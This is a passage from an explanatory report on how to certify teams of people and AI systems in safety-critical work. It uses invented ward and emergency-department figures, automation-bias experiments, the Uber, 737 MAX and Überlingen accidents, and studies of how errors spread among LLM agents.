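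Understanding a system's design lets engineers conclude more from the same tests. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if examining the design has made engineers 95% confident that the system contains no faults, n hours without a failure can justify expecting about 10n more. Without that confidence, the same n hours would justify only an even chance of another n.

A factor of ten is small when the target is a billion hours, which fits Littlewood and Strigini's earlier conclusion that prior evidence helps only a little. Bloomfield and Rushby get further by considering one year at a time. A new system might run for 100,000 hours in total in its first year, because only a few copies are in service. About 10,000 hours of testing would then be enough, and each year without a failure would support approval for the next, when more copies are flying. Bloomfield and Rushby accept the safety researcher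 Philip Koopman's point that early users face a greater risk, but argue that the risk is tolerable at every stage. The method depends on conditions staying the same, so a software update or a new way of using the system can undermine it.

The argument fails for machine learning because engineers have no grounds for the initial 95%. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough, and engineers can't trace a weight back to a requirement. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible at present to understand a learned component well enough to justify that figure. They propose trusting the component as little as possible and adding guards, simpler systems that check its behaviour during use and intervene when it breaks a limit. For example, if an AI flies a drone, a conventional navigation system can check that the drone stays inside a permitted area and steer it back if it leaves.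 The safety claim then depends mostly on the guard, which engineers can understand.

This works only if the guard has reliable information. A guard on a self-driving car must locate pedestrians, and it usually also has to rely on machine learning to do so. In a fatal collision in Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car detected a woman walking with a bicycle 5.6 seconds before impact. The car classified her as a vehicle, then as something else, and later as a bicycle, and never determined her path. A guard that used the same classifications would have had the same problem. Adding a second, differently built system should help, but Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to verify that the two would fail independently.

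On the ward, a guard could be a simple program that sounds the alert whenever a patient's pulse or blood pressure crosses a fixed limit, whatever the AI's rating. Engineers could check this program thoroughly, and it might catch some of the AI's 5 misses. It wouldn't help if someone had mistyped a dangerous blood pressure as normal, or if heart drugs kept the patient's pulse steady. Tighter limits would catch more patients but also cause more false alarms, which the nurse can silence.

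### The nurse has no source code

In test TFF, the patient's risk is high, someone has silenced the alert, and the sensor works. The alert stays quiet, as it should, so the program passes. None of the four tests measures how often this situation occurs on the ward.

The AI rates 145 patients high in every 1,000 patient-nights, and 100 of those ratings are false alarms. A nurse who has answered many false alarms may start silencing alerts. If nurses silence the alert for one in ten of the 45 patients whom the AI correctly rates high, and don't reach them in time, the ward has 4 or 5 extra misses per 1,000 patient-nights, more than twice the limit. These misses would occur even though the code is correct and coverage is still 100%.

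A full explanation of the AI wouldn't solve this. Engineers might be able to derive the rating for any record, but they would have no comparable description of the nurse. They could write a formal model of how she works, but they would then need evidence that she works that way. They also couldn't predict which records the AI will receive, because her visits help produce them. She develops her habit of silencing alerts in response to the AI's false alarms, so an inspector who examined the AI alone, or watched her work without it, wouldn't find the habit.

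Bloomfield and Rushby observe that failures in complex systems often come from unexpected interactions between components that all work as required. They think engineers often overlook these interactions because they draw the system's boundary too narrowly and leave out the people and organisations around it. In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense calls code coverage an important measure for software components, but warns that it doesn't necessarily indicate whether the entire system has been tested adequately. The guidebook covers machines that act physically and excludes decision aids such as the ward's AI, but the warning applies at least as strongly to that AI, since every effect it has on a patient depends on what a nurse does.

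Trials of the whole team also miss some faults, and glass-box tests can catch some of these. Suppose a pulse sensor fails on average once in 10,000 patient-nights. An eleven-month trial covering 10,000 patient-nights would have about a 37% chance of including no sensor failure. Even if one occurred, the program with the misplaced brackets would raise no alarm for a low-risk patient, and the nurses might not notice anything unusual. A tester who reads the code can expose the fault with one more test.

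## How people change their behaviour when they work with AI

To predict how often a nurse and an AI will both miss a patient, a certifier has to know how the nurse works when she can see the AI's ratings. Testing the nurse and the AI separately doesn't measure this. In experiments with doctors, working with an AI has changed their behaviour enough that the doctor and AI together performed worse than one of them alone.

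### Why separate scores do not combine

The figures in this emergency department example, like those for the ward, are invented. An AI reads the notes that staff take when a patient arrives and rates the case as high or low urgency. A nurse sees the rating and decides who needs a doctor at once. Over several years, 10,000 patients with real emergencies arrive. The AI misses 200 of them (2%) by rating them low urgency, while nurses working without the AI miss 500 (5%).

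The chance that both miss the same patient is

P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(nurse misses, given that the AI missed).

Tests of the AI supply the first factor. For the second, a certifier who has only separate scores for the AI and the nurses will probably use 5%, the nurses' miss rate when they work without the AI. Like the prediction for the ward, this assumes that the AI and the nurses miss patients independently. Multiplying the two factors then gives 0.1%, or 10 patients in 10,000.

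Now suppose that nurses who can see the ratings miss 60% of the emergencies the AI rates low and 1% of those it rates high.

| AI's rating | Emergencies | Share the nurses miss | Patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 60% | 120 |
| High | 9,800 | 1% | 98 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 218 |

The team misses 218 patients, about 22 times as many as predicted. That is still fewer than half of the 500 that nurses miss alone, so a study comparing nurses with and without the AI would show a large improvement. But it is slightly more than the 200 that the AI misses alone.

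The prediction left out the 98 because it assumed that nurses act on every high rating. The total is very sensitive to this assumption: each additional percentage point of correct high ratings that nurses dismiss adds 98 missed patients, compared with only 2 for each additional percentage point of the AI's errors that they overlook.

The patients rated low may be harder to recognise, or the rating may make nurses look less carefully. A tester can separate these effects by giving the AI's 200 misses to nurses who can't see the ratings. If those nurses miss 15%, the difficulty of the cases explains 30 of the 120 misses, and the other 90 come from the ratings' effect on the nurses.

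### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the AI gave no prompt. For example, a nurse might leave a low-rated chart unopened and so miss a patient.

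*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left one group's recommendations unaltered and put deliberate errors into the other group's recommendations for three of the six cases.

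Graders who didn't know which group a physician belonged to gave the first group an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Half the second group's recommendations were sound, so each flawed one may have lowered the score for that case by about 28 points. Using the AI was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician. The course didn't make physicians immune to flawed recommendations, but the trial can't show whether the course helped because it had no untrained group for comparison.

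*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that comes closer to measuring the missing factor in the formula. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

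So even the experts got more than half of these cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. A certificate can't use numbers from this experiment, because there was no real AI and nearly a third of the later suggestions were false. The comparison also combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. But the experiment shows how much a reader's error rate can depend on the suggested answer, and that experience reduces this dependence without removing it.

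*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. For example, a nurse is more likely to accept a low rating without checking it if she would have to read three days of notes than if she could look at the patient in the next bed.

### Attention and first answers

People tend to monitor a machine less closely when it rarely fails. This loss of vigilance can be hard to tell apart from anchoring, in which the first answer people see pulls their judgement towards it. One proposed remedy for both is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's.

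Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this remedy on 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI that the researchers described as 96% accurate. The recordings came in four blocks of ten, and the AI's answers were 90% correct in the first block, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The others answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs.

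The participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every block contained the same ten recordings in a different order, so harder cases can't explain the fall. In the group that answered first, the initial answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, so the fall came from physicians who changed correct answers to match a failing AI. Answering first didn't prevent the fall, and that group ended the last block with 52% correct, compared with 65% for the other group.

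After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes. Physicians' confidence in their own judgement had dropped sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. If so, an accurate report of a good black-box test can make people worse at catching the system's later failures.

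The physicians did provide some protection, since they still got more than half the cases right in the last block, where every answer from the AI was wrong. The setting was artificial because participants had little information about the patient besides the recording, and the AI deteriorated faster than most real systems would. In the last block the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, so they can't say how much of the final drop came from the mismatch.

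People don't always overcome an AI's mistaken first answer when they see the results of their decisions. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to treat a series of fictitious patients. An AI had wrongly divided the patients into those highly sensitive to a medicine and those hardly sensitive to it. Feedback showed that both groups responded equally well, but the physicians had difficulty learning this.

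Relaxing can be reasonable when the risk is low. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a small plane that could fly itself with a test pilot on board. During take-off and landing, the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengages the autopilot. In cruise, where the pilot would have more time to recover, trust rose gradually and the hand moved away. The evidence is thin, because only five people took part and they rated their trust afterwards from recordings. But it suggests that testers should measure vigilance in each phase of a task, including the long uneventful ones.

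### Unused advice and unplanned work

The 98 patients in the second row of the table show the opposite problem. The AI was right about them, but the nurses didn't act. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance and related biases in ten of them, but also found clinicians who dismissed alerts or distrusted the AI from the start. In some studies, people lost trust in the AI after seeing it make an error, even though it was still performing within the expected range. False alarms can have the same effect, as with the nurses who silence the ward's alert.

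People can also fail to use good advice even when there have been no false alarms. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well by itself.

An AI can also change the amount and kind of work people do. *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023) warns that when designers overestimate an AI, people may suddenly have to take over tasks nobody planned for them, without the time or resources. In the emergency department, the AI might fail on notes written in an unfamiliar format and return fifty unrated patients to the nurse in the busiest hour of the night. Her unaided score of 5% came from a normal workload, so it wouldn't apply to that hour.

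Responsibility can also become unclear. A nurse may expect the AI to catch her oversights, while the AI's developer expects her to catch its errors. The experiments above don't isolate this effect, but it contributed to at least one well-documented death.

### The Uber test car

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software detected her but never correctly predicted where she was going. Uber had put an operator in the driver's seat because it expected the software to fail sometimes.

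In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what the operator did. She had completed three weeks of training and had supervised the car on this route 73 times. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. On the night of the crash, her phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final glance began 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds.

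Investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and prevent the crash. They ruled out the operator's experience and her knowledge of the system as factors, so she might well have passed a driving test that week.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such situations, because a false alarm could cause a violent and unnecessary manoeuvre. The operator was supposed to take over during that second if the danger was real, but she was relying on the software to monitor the road, and the car gave her no alert when the delay began. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than 4 metres from the pedestrian.

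She was also the only remaining backup. Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking, partly to prevent radar interference. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

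Watching television at the wheel broke company rules, and the NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. But the crash also reveals something about teams, because the NTSB called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor an automated system less carefully than they should. It listed Uber's failure to guard against this complacency among the contributing factors. Supervisors rarely looked at the video from the cameras that filmed operators.

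The NTSB's review of earlier research also found that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. If so, making the car fail less often could make its operator more likely to miss the next failure. A single crash can't show how large this effect is. But if hazards had arisen at random times during this trip, about a third would have begun while the operator was looking down. That figure would not have appeared in her driving record or the car's.

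### When teams do better than their members

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare results across different tasks, it used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23).

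These averages hide a sharp division. When the human was the better member, the team usually beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a human usually made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

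Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong. The participants were poor at spotting fake reviews, so they probably overruled the AI when it was right.

Even the bird-watching team made more errors than its members' separate scores would suggest. If the members' errors were independent, and the team always chose the right answer when either member had it, about 5% of its answers would be wrong (27% × 19%). In fact, 10% were wrong. For the hotel reviews, the same calculation gives 12%, but the team got 31% wrong.

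The ward has the less favourable combination, because its AI misses fewer patients than a nurse does but the nurse makes the final decision. Choosing whom to visit is also a choice among fixed options, and on such tasks teams did worse on average than their better member alone (g = −0.27). Teams did better than their better member on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images (g = 0.19), but there were too few of these tasks to rule out chance.

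Most of the AI systems in that analysis were not generative. The same researchers have since built a system of AI agents that searches for new experiments on generative AI, extracts their results and updates the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever member did better alone (g = −0.35).

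Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone, so the second figure is based on much less evidence than the first. For the same reason, most of these experiments couldn't have shown that a team did worse than its AI. The researchers themselves checked the agents' work on samples of only 30 papers per stage. The results also vary so much between experiments that neither average can replace a trial of a particular team.

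Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, but it fits the mechanisms above, since a person with a separate job can't copy the AI's answer. The order of work may also matter. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, in which clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those who worked in sequence with it.

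Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) offer a more hopeful reading of the 2024 results in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. People in such experiments have little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Teams tended to beat their better member when participants got both feedback and explanations of the AI's answers (g = 0.3), but did worse than that member when participants got explanations without feedback (g = −0.31).

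The first of these figures comes from only 24 results, and the true value could be zero or slightly negative. No experiment in the set deliberately varied feedback. If Berger and colleagues are right, short trials with newcomers may underestimate how well an experienced team performs. But real work often provides poor feedback. A nurse who skips a low-rated chart usually finds that the patient was fine, because most low ratings are correct, and each time this happens she may become more likely to skip the next one.

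### Can data on individuals predict a team?

William Lawless, a researcher at Paine College in Georgia, doubts that facts about individuals can explain a team. In *Toward a Physics of Interdependence for Autonomous Human-Machine Systems* (2022), he argues that social science has studied groups by adding up data on separate people, which fails because members of a good team depend on each other. Once they fit together, he claims, nobody can take the team apart to find out what each member contributes. He expresses this idea through entropy, a measure of disorder. In his account, the structure of a well-fitted team produces no more entropy than its members would separately, while a badly fitted team produces at least as much.

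Lawless applies this to the Uber crash and concludes that the car and its operator never became a team because they remained independent, by which he means that neither kept the other informed. The car didn't recognise that the operator had stopped watching, or stop safely in response. Statistically, though, they were far from independent. The operator could look away because the car usually drove well. If her attention had been independent of the car's performance, she would probably have seen the pedestrian. Certifiers therefore need to know which meaning of "independent" an argument relies on.

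The evidence supports part of his claim. Separate miss rates of 2% and 5% are compatible with anything from 0 to 200 joint misses in 10,000 emergencies, even if nobody changes how they work. In the heart-sound experiment, the physicians' unaided accuracy stayed the same while their accuracy with the AI fell, so nobody could have predicted the fall from their unaided scores.

The stronger claim, that data on individuals can't be recombined at all, goes too far. Berger and colleagues note that when people and an AI judge cases separately and a statistical formula merges their answers, the combination reliably beats both. Separate scores are of some use even when the members interact. In the 2024 analysis, knowing which member was better helped predict whether the team would gain or lose. The entropy argument doesn't settle the question, because someone would first have to measure the entropy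 of a nurse, an AI and the pair on a common scale.

The emergency department's figure of 218 misses is itself calculated from data on individuals, namely the AI's error rate and the nurses' miss rates for each kind of rating. The calculation works because the nurses' rates describe how they perform when working with the AI. Getting such rates requires observing nurses as they use the AI on cases where it is wrong, as researchers at Ohio State University have done. An update to the AI may change the nurses' rates.

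## How one error spreads through a team

When the AI misses an emergency and the nurse doesn't notice, the patient still needs care, usually more of it and later in the night, and the nurse has to take that time from somebody else. The figure of 218 missed emergencies doesn't include this effect on others because it treats each patient separately.

### A cascade on the ward

Suppose someone mistypes the ward patient's blood pressure at ten in the evening, so he gets a low rating and no visit. At two in the morning, an assistant finds him confused and cold. The nurse spends the next ninety minutes with him, and in that time another patient, whom the AI has correctly rated high, gets worse without a visit.

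One typing mistake has now caused two misses at the hospital. The second patient's rating was right and the nurse had seen it, so neither a test of the AI nor a test of how carefully she reads ratings would have predicted that miss.

The team had several chances to stop this. The record software could have flagged a blood pressure reading that differed sharply from the previous one, or the nurse could have noticed how pale the man looked as she walked past. Catching the mistake at half past ten would have taken five minutes, but by two o'clock it took ninety. A certifier therefore needs to know how quickly a team catches errors as well as how often.

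Chains of AI agents can also fail when one agent accepts another's flawed output. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents working in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents gave a confident answer without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that this is typical, because an agent tends to treat a flawed input as a valid starting point, whereas a human colleague might question it.

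### Common-cause failure

Suppose the hospital uses the same AI on ten wards, and an update to the record system switches temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit. All ten copies misjudge patients on the same night, though no copy has passed an error to another. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several team members fail at once.

If each copy fails on one night in 1,000 and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same night is one in 10³⁰. If every failure comes from a shared update, the chance is one in 1,000. Cutting the connections between the wards would stop a cascade, but not failures from a shared update. An eleventh copy checking the others wouldn't help either, but a nurse with her own thermometer might notice the problem at once.

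In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave teams of AI agents questions that required facts from several documents. They planted a factual error either in the material that all the agents shared or in the input of just one. On average across six ways of organising the team, the shared error lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. The error given to one agent lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points, presumably because the others still had correct information.

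### How many errors follow from one

A simple model shows why spread matters. Let R be the average number of further errors that each error directly triggers. One initial error triggers R more, those trigger R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the total is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

That is 2 errors at R = 0.5 and 10 at R = 0.9. If R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and errors keep spreading until someone intervenes or there is nothing left for them to affect.

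Component tests estimate how often errors start. They usually give each member correct inputs, so they provide no information about R. Suppose the hospital replaces an AI that starts 4 errors per 1,000 patient-nights with one that starts 2. The nurses trust the new AI more and check it less, and R rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The total then rises from 8 errors to 20, even though the new AI starts half as many errors when tested alone.

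R depends on how many later decisions rely on an error and how often nobody catches it. If three decisions rely on each error and each goes wrong 30% of the time, R is 0.9. An extra check that cuts the 30% to 20% lowers R to 0.6 and the total from 10 errors to 2.5. When R is close to 1, small mistakes in estimating it also matter, since an R of 0.95 rather than 0.9 gives 20 errors rather than 10.

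The model is only a rough guide. R is an average, and the same average can come from many short chains or a few disastrous ones. The model counts a wasted visit and a death as one error each. It keeps R constant, but a nurse who has just lost ninety minutes will probably check less carefully for the rest of the night. It also ignores single causes that produce several errors, how long each error goes unnoticed, and who passes work to whom.

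### Error spread among AI agents

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, take account of who passes work to whom in a model that resembles those for epidemics. In each round of work, an agent that relies on a false statement passes it on to any agent reading its output with probability β. An agent that has adopted the statement drops it with probability δ. While few agents have adopted it, the statement spreads if

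β × ρ > δ,

where ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. For five agents that all read one another's output, ρ is 4.

When Xie and colleagues fitted this model to four arrangements of agents, β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92, but δ never exceeded 0.025. The agents hardly ever dropped a planted falsehood, and by the end an average of 82% to 100% of them had adopted it.

This seems hard to reconcile with the loss of only 2 to 4 points when Yu and colleagues misled a single agent. The results probably differ partly because Yu and colleagues counted wrong final answers, while Xie and colleagues counted agents that repeated or relied on the falsehood. An agent can repeat a false detail that doesn't affect the answer. A certifier who reads that errors "spread" through a team should therefore check what the researchers counted.

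The same caution applies to the error figures in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which tested 260 configurations of models, tasks and team structures. The paper reported that, relative to a single agent, errors in the agents' work records multiplied by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked separately and the system merely combined their results, and by 4.4 when a central agent coordinated the work.

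These factors can't be multiples of the failure rate. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers a simple case in which n agents err independently, each with probability p, and any one error spoils the result. The team then fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most n times p. Kim and colleagues used no more than four agents, so in this case a team's failure rate would be at most four times a single agent's. The success rate they measured fell from 46.6% for a single agent to 37.0% for separate agents, so failures rose by a factor of about 1.2. After allowing for other differences between the teams, they found no significant link between error amplification and performance. The separate agents didn't communicate, so the 17.2 reflects duplicated, unchecked work more than errors spreading between agents.

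Other researchers have read records of failed runs to find out what went wrong. MAST, a 2025 project summarised in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), sorted 1,642 records from seven agent frameworks into 14 kinds of failure, which fell into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. Such a list shows where to look for problems, but not how often the same problems occur in runs that end well.

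Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) added that comparison in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They ran 7,300 tasks in which agents discussed a problem over several rounds, and 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. They analysed 3,211 of these failures and compared them with 500 successes.

| Problem found in the discussion | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
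| Failure to recover from an error | 37% | 94% |
| Agreement reached too early | 20% | 71% |
| Wrong view of the question that persisted | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful runs, and 91% of the successful runs contained at least one error. In the failed runs, the agents didn't correct their errors. This is partly true by definition, since agents that end with a wrong answer have not corrected it. But their round-by-round answers also suggest that errors often persist. When most agents started with a wrong answer, the group corrected it only about a third of the time. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, but letting agents look up evidence cut the failure rate from 75% to 36% on two sets of questions. The agents were open models, some very small, so the overall failure rate of 49% is a poor guide to how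 often the best current systems fail.

Testers can learn something about how errors spread without running the whole team on every case. Yu and colleagues measured how each agent's output changed when its input contained an error, then combined these responses along the team's connections. Their predictions of how strongly errors would get through under different conditions had a rank correlation of about 0.84 with the measured results. Tests of individual members can therefore help to estimate R if testers deliberately supply bad inputs. The method was better at ranking the effects than at predicting their size. The models also stayed fixed throughout, whereas a nurse's response to a wrong rating changes as she gets used to the AI, so testers would have to measure it again after she had worked with it for some time.

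### Error spread between AI and people

There is less evidence on chains that include people. In the trial in Pakistan, researchers put errors into ChatGPT's recommendations and measured how much worse the physicians' diagnoses became. This tested only the link from recommendation to diagnosis. Because the physicians worked on written cases, the trial could not show how a wrong diagnosis affected the next test, treatment or patient.

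In August 2026, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, proposed some longer chains based on a review of research in healthcare, journalism, defence and other fields. They divide collaboration into four stages: allocating tasks, working together, giving feedback, and long-term adoption. They also group the risks into six clusters:

- trusting the AI too much or too little
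- mental overload
- unclear responsibility
- loss of skill
- goals that differ between the AI and its users
- anxiety and stress about AI

One proposed chain starts with an AI that gives long explanations. Checking them tires its users, who start taking shortcuts and accepting answers they should question, a pattern called automation bias. They then get less practice at the task and lose skill, which makes them more anxious and more inclined to leave work to the AI. Remedies can also set off chains. For example, making people justify each decision may reduce over-reliance, but it adds to their workload.

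Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the strength and direction of these links are largely untested. Overload might cause misplaced trust, or people who trust an AI too much might take on more work than they can check. The taxonomy gives a certifier a useful list of things to measure, but no value for R. Several of the links would also take months or years to develop, so a trial of a few weeks would miss them.

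### The Boeing 737 MAX

Accident investigations give more detail about how people and machines fail together. The two accidents here involved conventional automation, not AI that learned from data, but in both, people and machines shared a task and flight recorders preserved the sequence of events.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to counteract this. It adjusted the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the main wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor's reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

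The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains how Boeing assessed the danger of MCAS activating by mistake. Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, counteract it immediately with the normal controls, and follow the procedure they had learned for a runaway stabiliser. Partly because of these assumptions, it rated the hazard "major", less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

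Boeing also had pilots try the situation in a simulator, where it moved the stabiliser as far and as fast as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the force on the control column and noticed the nose drop. The rating stayed at "major". But Boeing had produced the movement directly, without simulating a faulty sensor. In a real aircraft, the sensor's false reading would also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. Boeing never tested how pilots would respond to the stabiliser movement together with these warnings.

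On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the one on the other side. The stick shaker started during take-off. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down and the crew brought it back up more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few movements, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had a similar fault. That crew switched off the electric trim, which disabled MCAS, but the aircraft was already badly out of balance. The recorded data suggest that they switched the trim back on about half a minute before impact. MCAS activated again, and 157 people died.

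The false reading was the local error. MCAS acted on it and changed the situation by pushing the nose down, while the alerts took attention the pilots needed to diagnose the fault. The single bad reading was also a common cause, because it both activated MCAS and set off the alerts that made the activation harder to recognise.

On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, another crew had faced the same fault and landed safely. The captain switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, and switched it off for good when the problem returned. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses differed across all three flights and that none matched Boeing's assumptions.

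### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had TCAS, a collision warning system that works independently of air traffic control. When two aircraft with TCAS come too close, the systems coordinate and tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, reconstructed the last minute in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

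| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | The Tupolev starts to descend; TCAS tells its crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev crew |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports by radio that it is descending on TCAS advice |
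| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb. The pilot in command replied, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. The Boeing crew followed their own TCAS command, so both aircraft descended.

The local error was that the controller noticed too late that the two aircraft were approaching each other at the same height. He was busy with a delayed flight and working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice his managers had tolerated for years. Technical work that night had removed the visual conflict warning from his screen, and the direct phone lines to neighbouring control centres were down for more than eleven minutes. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision, and he and his colleagues tried eleven times to phone. The Boeing crew's radio message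 might still have alerted the first controller, but he didn't take it in because another aircraft was calling him on a different frequency.

Both aircraft held valid certificates, the crews and controllers held valid licences, and the BFU found no sign that TCAS had malfunctioned. But none of this established what a crew would do if TCAS and a controller gave opposite instructions. The Tupolev crew had received TCAS training but had never practised with it in a simulator, because the available simulators didn't have it. Their operations manual gave the controller priority, and international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. TCAS also could not send its advice to the controller, who therefore repeated an instruction that conflicted with it. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, the international rules changed in November 2003 to give TCAS priority over controllers.

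### Were these cascades predictable?

Investigators start from a crash and work backwards, which can make each step seem to lead inevitably to the next. Anyone who studies only accidents will overestimate how readily errors spread, because errors that stop spreading early rarely end in an accident.

A simple case shows how large this bias can be. Suppose each error triggers exactly one more error half the time and none the rest of the time, so R is 0.5. About 6% of chains will reach five errors. If investigators see only those chains, the average chain they study will contain six errors, five of which triggered another. They would estimate R at 5/6, or about 0.83, and conclude that chains average six errors, when the true average is two.

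Even with the full record, people may disagree about what caused a failure. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that teams of AI agents often finish a task wrongly without any error message. Several AI judges given the same final answer and the correct answer sometimes disagreed about why the team had failed.

The objection is weaker against the claim that someone should have tested these interactions. People could know that a false sensor reading would set off several alerts without foreseeing a particular crash, and the FAA's own rules already required alerts to be intelligible when several occurred together. The NTSB also points to a 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry that found that methods for predicting how people would respond to failures needed improvement. There was also a warning before Überlingen, when two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board nearly collided in January 2001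 after a controller's instruction conflicted with TCAS (Albright, 2012, *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*).

Accidents can therefore help engineers decide which interactions to check in advance for dangerous paths, but engineers can't estimate R from them. To estimate R on the ward, the hospital would have to follow every error it could find, including mistyped blood pressures that a nurse corrected five minutes later.

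## Finding hazards in the interaction before trials begin

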